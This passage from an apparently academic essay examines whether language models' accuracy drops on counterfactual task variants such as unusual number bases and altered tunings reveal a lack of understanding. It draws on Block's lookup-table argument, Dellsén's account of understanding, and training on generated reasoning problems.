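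Chain-of-thought prompting, which has the model write out its steps, reduced GPT-4's drop on two-digit sums from 76.6 to 59.6 points in base 9, from 61.6 to 41.7 in base 11 and from 37.0 to 24.2 in base 16. In base 8, however, the drop grew from 17.7 to 38.0 points. Wu and colleagues offer two possible reasons why writing out steps sometimes lowers accuracy. The instruction to think step by step may lead a model to treat an easy task as a hard one, or the model may have memorised answers that it can't derive.

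A drop can also shrink because the model gets worse at the default task. When GPT-4 gave ukulele chords immediately, it got 39.8 percent right in standard tuning and an average of 1.9 percent in four altered tunings. With chain of thought, it got 20.4 percent right in standard tuning and 10.2 percent in the altered ones. The drop shrank from about 38 points to 10, but more than two thirds of that change came from GPT-4 doing worse in standard tuning.

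More recent results also suggest that written reasoning helps most where the intuitive answer is wrong. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) compares ordinary probability exercises with counterintuitive ones designed to trigger common biases. Sixteen models averaged 96 percent on the ordinary exercises, and nine scored above 99 percent. Chain of thought helped only modestly on these exercises, but much more on the counterintuitive ones. We would expect this if many of the failures came from answering too quickly. However, some of the contrast was inevitable because the ordinary exercises left little room for improvement.

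Repeated attempts also enlarge the budget. In the base-7 tests, the smallest model's success rate on three-digit sums rose from 8 percent on the first attempt to 98 percent within 32 attempts. Guessing can't explain this gain, because 32 different guesses would include the right sum only about one time in ten at best. The model made no such progress on the longest multiplication problems. Across all 320 combinations of model, base, operation and length, Liu and colleagues found large gains from repetition mainly where first-attempt accuracy was between 5 and 35 percent. A model with a low first-attempt score may therefore be able to solve the problems occasionally or almost never.

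However, if a problem counts as solved after one success in 32 attempts, someone else has to recognise the right answer. A student who gives 32 different answers to an addition problem, one of them correct, hasn't shown that they can add. How much this matters depends on the account of understanding. If understanding is an ability of the kind Hills describes, a model that usually draws the wrong conclusion has at most a weak form of it. If understanding is a kind of knowledge, we can more easily say that the model has it but often fails to use it.

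An appeal to a larger budget is reasonable when it predicts that the drop will shrink as the budget grows because accuracy on the variant improves. Without such a prediction, it could excuse every failure. If more working, checking and further attempts don't raise the variant score, the appeal has failed.

### Would a person who understands do equally well?

People also sometimes do worse under unusual conditions. The students who judged arguments made many more mistakes when logic conflicted with their beliefs, although they clearly had some grasp of logic. Wu and colleagues accept that people might do worse on altered tasks in a fixed amount of time. If people who understand a task can still do worse when it is altered, a drop alone can't prove that a model lacks understanding.

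Mathematics educators have used unfamiliar number bases to test how well trainee teachers understand ordinary decimals. For example, is 0.2 in base 3 equal to 0.2 in base 5? Is one-half in base 3 equal to one-half in base 5?

The numeral 0.2 stands for different numbers in base 3 and base 5. The first place after the point counts tenths in base 10, thirds in base 3 and fifths in base 5, so 0.2 is 2/3 in base 3 and 2/5 in base 5. One-half is the same number in every base, although we write it as 0.111… in base 3 and 0.222… in base 5.

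Some wrong answers to such questions would count more against a student's understanding than others. Suppose a student converting 0.21 from base 3 to a fraction correctly writes 2/3 + 1/9, but then gets 8/9 instead of 7/9. The student knows what the places mean and has made a slip in addition. A student who says that one-half has a different value in different bases may have confused a number with the way we write it. That confusion would be a gap in their understanding of decimals, even if it had never caused a mistake in base 10.

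Even then, we would have to ask how the student interpreted the question. "One-half in base 3" could refer to the number or to the digits that represent it, and the digits do change. A short follow-up question would usually settle which one the student meant, and researchers can ask a model the same question.

People's mistakes are therefore a reason to weaken the argument's general claim, but not to abandon it. A person who understands why we carry between columns should do about as well in base 9 as in base 10 *given enough time*, apart from occasional slips. People also don't always do worse on altered tasks. The adults who solved letter-string puzzles did as well with an invented list of symbols as with the ordinary alphabet.

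It is also hard to make test conditions equally unfamiliar to people and models. Bhattacharya and colleagues point out that there are over 7,000 languages, so a person who solves a puzzle about a language's number system is unlikely to have met that system before. A model trained on much of the web may have read a description of it. McCoy and colleagues add that tests designed for people tend to reveal what models have in common with people and to miss weaknesses that only models have, such as doing worse because the right answer is an improbable sentence. Human scores can therefore show what understanding requires, but a model may reach the same score as a person in a different way.

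### What the size of a drop measures

It is tempting to treat a larger drop as a sign of more recitation. We can test this with a simple model. Suppose a system recites its way through a share *r* of the default items and always gets them right. It works out the rest with a general method, which has the same accuracy *V* as on the variant. Its accuracy on the default task is then

*D* = *r* + (1 − *r*)*V*

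and rearranging gives

*r* = (*D* − *V*)/(1 − *V*)

The table applies this formula to some of GPT-4's results with chain of thought.

| Task | *D* | *V* | Drop (points) | *r* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sums in base 9, no examples | 0.982 | 0.386 | 59.6 | 0.97 |
| Sums in base 9, 16 examples | 0.999 | 0.884 | 11.5 | 0.99 |
| Sums in base 8, 8 examples | 1.000 | 0.997 | 0.3 | 1.00 |
| Sums in base 8, 16 examples | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0 | 0 |
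| Working out what a program prints | 0.735 | 0.248 | 48.7 | 0.65 |
| Guitar chords | 0.425 | 0.173 | 25.2 | 0.30 |

With 16 examples, the drop in base 9 was about a fifth of its original size, yet the estimated share of recited sums rose slightly. We can see why by writing the formula as

1 − *r* = (1 − *D*)/(1 − *V*)

The share that the system doesn't recite is its error rate on the default task divided by its error rate on the variant. When the system makes almost no mistakes on the default task, this fraction is close to 0 and *r* is close to 1, unless the variant score is almost perfect too. A few answers can change the estimate greatly. In the base-8 rows, it fell from 1 to 0 when GPT-4 was given 16 examples instead of 8, although GPT-4 got only one more base-10 sum wrong out of 1,000 and two more base-8 sums right.

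The estimate also assumes that the general method is no more accurate under the usual conditions than under the altered ones. GPT-4 might use one general method for all bases and apply it more reliably in base 10 because it has had far more practice there. If that method is 98.2 percent accurate in base 10, it accounts for the whole default score and *r* is 0. The two scores are compatible with any value of *r* from 0 to 0.97, so neither the drop nor the formula measures how much a model recites.

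The size of a drop also does not show how much understanding is missing. Someone who understands everything about columns except that the carrying point depends on the base would get every base-9 sum in this test wrong, since each has a different answer in base 10. That one missing dependence relation would cause a drop of about 100 points. Someone with several other misconceptions might lose only a few points if they seldom affected the answer.

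### Controls that would make a drop informative

A better test of base-9 addition would rule out the competing explanations one at a time. Researchers could take these precautions:

- Match the sums in the two bases for the number of carries and the length of the answers. Include some sums, such as 14 + 23, whose answer shouldn't change.
- Make the sums long enough that the model gets perhaps 80 to 90 percent right in base 10, so that its score can move in either direction.
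- Ask for the next number after 18 in the same answer as the sum, and report separately on the answers that get this right.
- Compare a common base with a rare one, and ordinary tasks that have probable answers with ordinary tasks that have improbable ones. This gives an idea of how much unfamiliarity costs when the rule hasn't changed.
- Increase the limit on written working until neither score improves, and report both scores as well as the drop.
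- Use enough items. With independent samples, it takes nearly 700 in each version to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a fall from 90 to 85 percent. Matched pairs can reduce this number.
- Change only one thing, as Bhattacharya and colleagues did when they varied only the base behind the unknown symbols in their puzzles.

Researchers should also sort the wrong answers by type. The correct answer to 27 + 62 in base 9 is 100. A model that carries at ten will answer 89, while one that carries at nine but makes slips will give various wrong answers, such as 90 or 101. When a sum has different answers in the two bases, using the ordinary rule produces a predictable error. If most of the lost points came from these errors, use of the ordinary rule would be the main cause of the drop. If few did, recitation could explain only a small part of it.

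Even a predictable error doesn't show that the model couldn't apply the other rule. The small reasoning model that added 66 and 50 in base 7 gave the base-10 answer, although it could do the sum correctly. Researchers would therefore have to repeat the test with a larger reasoning budget and see whether the base-10 answers disappear.

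## What success on altered tasks shows

A model could pass a test with all these controls, adding as well in base 9 as in base 10, and still have little or no grasp of how sums depend on the base. In the extreme case, it would have all the answers stored.

### A store of right answers

The philosopher Ned Block described a machine of this kind in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), where he argued against the view that intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone might type. In his example, programmers list every possible hour-long typed conversation in which one party's replies all make sense. The list is enormous but finite, because a typist can type only so much in an hour. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. When the person answers, the machine finds the conversations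 that begin with those three sentences and types the fourth from one of them, and so on until the hour is up.

The machine would always reply sensibly, but Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun. Block compares it to a person who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The games may be brilliant, but they are no evidence that the person in the middle is good at chess.

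We could make the same kind of machine for sums. Each row of its table would contain a base, two numerals and the right answer, so the row for 27 + 62 in base 9 would contain 100. The machine would do equally well in every base in the table. Asking it why the answer is 100 wouldn't help, because the programmers could store explanations too.

If grasping a relation is just being able to answer what-if questions about it, as Grimm proposed in 2006, this machine grasps how sums depend on the base. Dellsén's account leaves more room to deny that the machine understands sums. He counts any suitably interpreted structure of information as a model, so the table is arguably an excellent model of the dependence. Anyone can see what difference the base makes by comparing two rows that differ only in the base, but the machine never compares rows. If it doesn't understand sums, it must be because it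 doesn't *grasp* the model it contains, and Dellsén deliberately leaves open what grasping is.

Block allows that a system could be intelligent without working as we do. He imagines Martians who behave like us but process information very differently, and says it would be chauvinism to deny that they are intelligent. He claims only that some ways of producing the right behaviour, such as looking up stored replies, don't count as intelligent. He also admits he can't say what richer kind of processing intelligence requires. His argument therefore settles whether a lookup table is intelligent, but gives little guidance about language models, which do more than look up whole answers.

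### The counting reply

Block considers the objection that nobody could build his machine. He uses a rough figure of 10¹⁵ meaningful twenty-word sentences. If an hour's conversation contains 100 sentences, there are (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰, or 10¹⁵⁰⁰, possible conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replies that his machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence *is*.

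That is a good reply to someone who defines understanding as giving the right answers. But a test score is evidence about an actual system, and no actual system can contain a table too big to fit in the universe. What a model's success shows therefore depends heavily on the number of possible questions.

The sums of all 5,184 ordered pairs of two-digit numerals in base 9 would fit in about ten kilobytes, so a model could easily store them. But there are about 242 million ten-digit numerals in base 7 (6 × 7⁹), which make about 6 × 10¹⁶ ordered pairs. A trillion stored answers would cover only about one pair in 59,000. If a model got even a few randomly chosen sums of this length right, it would almost certainly be working them out.

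This rules out a table of whole answers, but a much smaller table of single-column sums would still work. To add column by column in base 7, a machine needs an answer for each pair of digits, with and without a carried 1, which makes 7 × 7 × 2, or 98, entries. Together with an instruction to move one column to the left each time, these are enough to add numbers of any length. Such a machine has only a fixed drill for base 7, like the decimal drill "carry at ten", and could not add correctly in base 8.

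We could expose the drill by changing the base, but the programmers could then add a table for every base up to 36, the largest that the ten digits and 26 letters can write. Together, the tables would have only 32,410 entries. The machine would then pass every addition test that Wu and colleagues set, although nothing in it represents what the bases have in common. It would fail in base 37, while a person who knows that you subtract the base and carry 1 would only need another symbol.

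Success on long sums is therefore good evidence against memorised answers, but evidence against separately memorised procedures requires success under many different conditions. Number bases are ideal for this because there is no largest base. Other conditions offer far less variety. For example, there are only 24 ways to match the four compass names to four directions, and a system could have memorised a separate procedure for each.

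Anyone who gives the counting reply also partly agrees with Block, because they treat a good score as a clue to how a system works. That would be pointless if the score were all there was to understanding. Block similarly argues that artificial intelligence researchers who want to amend the definition to exclude methods that need exponentially growing resources are judging a system partly by what goes on inside it.

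### Translating back to the familiar case

A system that can convert numerals to decimal and back doesn't need a separate addition table for each base. To add the base-9 numerals 27 and 62, it can convert them to 25 and 56, add those as usual to get 81, and convert 81 back to base 9 as 100.

This method still tests the system's grasp of the base, even though the system never carries at nine and may have memorised the only addition it does, 25 + 56. The base appears in both conversions, and the system will get them right across many bases only if it can use the fact that the left-hand digit counts nines in base 9, elevens in base 11 and so on. The method works because the quantities, unlike the numerals, don't depend on the base.

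For sums, it seems more reasonable to regard translation as a display of understanding. Whether the system has memorised 25 + 56 doesn't matter much, because the base affects only the two conversion steps. But the system displays an understanding of place value, and a student could convert numerals perfectly without seeing that place value is also why columns carry at nine.

Mistakes can help show which method a model used. If it adds directly in base 9 and drops the carry, it will answer 80. If it converts the numbers to decimal and drops the carry there, it will get 71 instead of 81, then convert that back to base 9 and answer 78. One wrong answer is weak evidence, but a few hundred could reveal a pattern, even when the model doesn't write out its steps.

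Wu and colleagues distinguish two kinds of change. Some, such as using a different number base or counting list positions from 1, force a system to work under the new conditions. Others, such as replacing words in logic problems or turning drawings upside down, are more superficial, and the system can undo them with a simple mapping.

Number bases don't fit this division very well, since converting to decimal is a fairly simple mapping. It may be more useful to ask what a system has to know to find and apply the mapping. To draw a house upside down on a canvas of height *H*, it can replace every vertical coordinate *y* with *H* − *y*. A system that works this out for itself knows exactly how the two drawings are related. Forbidding the shortcut would instead test whether it can draw upside down directly. Changing "headphones" back to "dogs" in a logic problem takes less knowledge, because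 the system only has to recognise the original problem.

On some altered tasks, a system can't get the answer by solving the usual problem and converting the result. In SET, for example, any two cards determine how many symbols the third must have under the usual rule, but the altered rule always leaves two possible numbers. Success on such a task is better evidence that the system can work with the new rule itself.

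In the melody task, a model could either shift each note from the usual key or follow the tune's steps along the new scale. Wu and colleagues didn't measure which method the models used, but errors would again help to suggest it. The fifth note of "Twinkle Twinkle Little Star" is A in C major, so in D flat major it should be B flat. A model that shifts the note one semitone too far will answer B, which isn't in the D flat major scale. Someone who counts steps along the scale might choose the wrong step, but would be unlikely to leave the scale.

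Either way, a musician who gets the notes right in all twelve keys knows how they depend on the key. Translation is slower and gives more chances for mistakes, so we should expect lower scores, but this doesn't count against a high score. Webb and colleagues defended GPT-4's use of code on letter-string puzzles on similar grounds.

### Training on variants

A model can also do well on a variant because it was trained on that variant. Reinforcement learning needs a large supply of problems whose answers a program can check, and the easiest way to get them is to have another program write them. Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025) published a library of more than 100 such generators in *REASONING GYM*. They also mention TextArena, a set of more than 57 text games, and Logic-RL, which generates logic puzzles.

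Reasoning Gym includes many of the same kinds of problem as the tests of altered tasks. One generator produces conversions between number bases, using bases 2 to 16 on its easy setting and 9 to 18 on its hard one. Another produces shift ciphers with every shift from 1 to 25. Reasoning Gym also includes programs in Brainfuck. The generator for logic puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie, may rename them sages and fools.

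This matters because a condition is unusual only relative to what a model has trained on. For a model that has solved thousands of conversion problems, base 9 may be close to a default condition, and a good score would show little about how well it handles unfamiliar ones. Stojanovski and colleagues say that generated problems remove worries about memorisation because no two are identical. Generating problems does help with memorised answers, but the easy setting for base conversion allows only about 210,000 different questions (1,001 numbers and 210 ordered pairs of bases). Fresh numbers also don't stop a model from learning a separate procedure for each base.

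It would be more impressive if training on some variants helped with others. Stojanovski and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on one category of tasks at a time and then tested it on tasks it hadn't practised. These are some of the results, in percent:

| Trained on | Tested on | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other algebra tasks | A new algebra task | 5.0 | 16.7 |
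| Other games | A new game | 0 | 3.3 |
| Algorithms | Algebra | 23.8 | 52.9 |
| Algorithms | Geometry | 0.8 | 23.2 |
| Logic | Pattern recognition | 11.6 | 24.9 |
| Games | ARC grid puzzles | 6.5 | 4.3 |

Stojanovski and colleagues see strong evidence of transferable reasoning skills. The gains in algebra and geometry are large, but some of them may come from better formatting. Early in training, the model was partly learning to put its answers in the required format. The scores in the table include no credit for format, but a checking program may still mark a right answer wrong if it can't find the answer. On the new game, the improvement was fewer than two problems in 50.

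Training on the library's mathematical tasks also raised this model's score on MATH, the collection of competition problems, from 48.5 to 58.2 percent. A Llama model of the same size gained only 1.1 points. On easier school problems, each model gained half a point, less than the margin of error.

Work with images suggests that variety in training matters. In *Gym-V* (2026), researchers trained a model on one of six categories of visual task and added up its improvements on held-out tasks from all six. Training on varied pattern and planning tasks gave a total of 33.1 points, while training on geometry gave 17.1 and made the model worse at some of the other tasks. These totals leave out losses, so the real difference is probably larger. *Gym-V* suggests that many of the geometry tasks only require reading a quantity off a picture, which encourages narrow shortcuts. In *PuzzleCraft* (2025),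 training on one kind of picture puzzle, such as jigsaws, made the model better at that puzzle but worse at others. Training on a mix of puzzles reduced the problem.

None of these experiments excluded particular values of a condition from training. To test whether a model has learned how sums depend on the base, researchers could train it on bases 2 to 16 except 9, then test it on bases 9 and 23. If it did well on both, it would have learned more than a separate routine for each base. Success on base 9 alone would be weaker evidence, because the model could be adjusting its routine for a neighbouring base.

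### A verdict or a profile

On Dellsén's account, understanding comes in degrees, though so far we have asked only whether a good score shows it. A physicist may understand Brownian motion, the jittering of tiny particles in a fluid, better than her graduate student, who understands it better than a first-year student. The degree depends on how accurate and comprehensive a person's model is. Dellsén notes in a footnote that their grasp of the model may also be stronger or weaker, but he doesn't develop the idea.

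This suggests reporting test results as a profile of which changes a system can follow, how far it can follow them, and how reliably. One system might add in any base but only up to four digits, while another might handle numbers of any length but only in bases 8, 10 and 16. A single average could hide this difference. Reliability should be reported separately, because a system that applies the right rule one time in ten differs from one that always applies a rule that is right only for small numbers.

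Tasks can also test how far a system can go by getting harder while the rules stay the same. On Reasoning Gym's hard settings, the reasoning model o3-mini scored 33.8 points lower on problems about graphs (networks of points and links) than on the easy settings, and 25.6 points lower on algorithms. Stojanovski and colleagues take such drops as a sign of "shallow competencies". But one task is to rotate a grid, which has up to 10 rows in the easy version and 25 to 50 in the hard one. Even someone who knows how to rotate a grid would make more mistakes on the larger one.

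In *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, Pang and Wang (2026) provide a good case for comparing a profile with a verdict. They gave a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model the code of a function that changes one string of digits into another, together with an output, and asked for several inputs that would produce it. Suppose the function replaces each digit with its remainder after division by 5. If the output is 2304, the first digit of the input must be 2 or 7, the second 3 or 8, the third 0 or 5 and the fourth 4 or 9, so 2304 and 7304 would both work. A system that ignored the code and guessed four-digit strings at random would be right about once in 625 attempts, or about once in ten million if the strings had ten digits.

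The model trained by reinforcement learning on 18 functions that keep the length of the string the same. Pang and Wang then tested it on functions it hadn't seen:

- On six new functions of the same kind, it scored about 90 percent.
- When they asked for three to six inputs instead of two, it still scored over 80 percent.
- On functions whose outputs differ in length from their inputs, it scored 6 percent.

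A strict reader would conclude that the model doesn't understand how to reverse a function. The code in the prompt always specifies how the output depends on the input. A model that could use this information would do so whether or not the length changes, so its 90 percent score must have depended on a feature that all the training functions shared. A graded reader would say that the model understands a limited range of functions. It can handle new ones and find more answers, but it almost always fails when the length changes. We often describe students this way, and we don't usually conclude that a student who fails at cubic equations never understood quadratic ones.

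Both readers accept the same scores but disagree about whether the failure changes how to interpret the earlier success. The strict reader takes understanding to be a single grasp of the dependence that applies in every case, so failure in one case is a reason to doubt the model's understanding in the others. For the graded reader, a gap makes the model's understanding less comprehensive but leaves the other parts intact.

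The disagreement is partly about where to set the threshold for the word "understand", which Dellsén would leave to the context, but it also matters how the model got its right answers. Pang and Wang had another language model sort the written reasoning into derivation, which works backwards through the function, and enumeration, which guesses whole strings. On the new functions of the familiar kind, 85 percent of the responses used derivation, which supports the graded reader because it suggests that the model wasn't succeeding by blind search. On the three hardest tests, the share fell below half, and most of the failures were long lists of guesses that ran to the token limit. The strict reader can cite this as evidence that the model stopped using a sound method when the task looked different. The figures are rough, since anything other than pure guessing counted as derivation.

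The scoring also favors the graded reading. A model that gives four right inputs when asked for five scores 80 percent on that problem. An overall score of just over 80 percent could therefore mean the model solved about four fifths of the problems completely, or that it left something out of almost every one. An exact-match score, which gives no credit for incomplete answers, would distinguish these cases.

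Pang and Wang trained a second model on a mixture of the original functions and functions for which each output has only one possible input. It did about as well as the first model on the familiar kind of problem, used derivation almost twice as often on the harder tests, and scored much higher when the length changed. Someone who thinks understanding comes in degrees can say that the second model understands more than the first. Someone who thinks it is all-or-nothing can say so only if the second model does about equally well on all the tests, and otherwise has to put both models in the same category.
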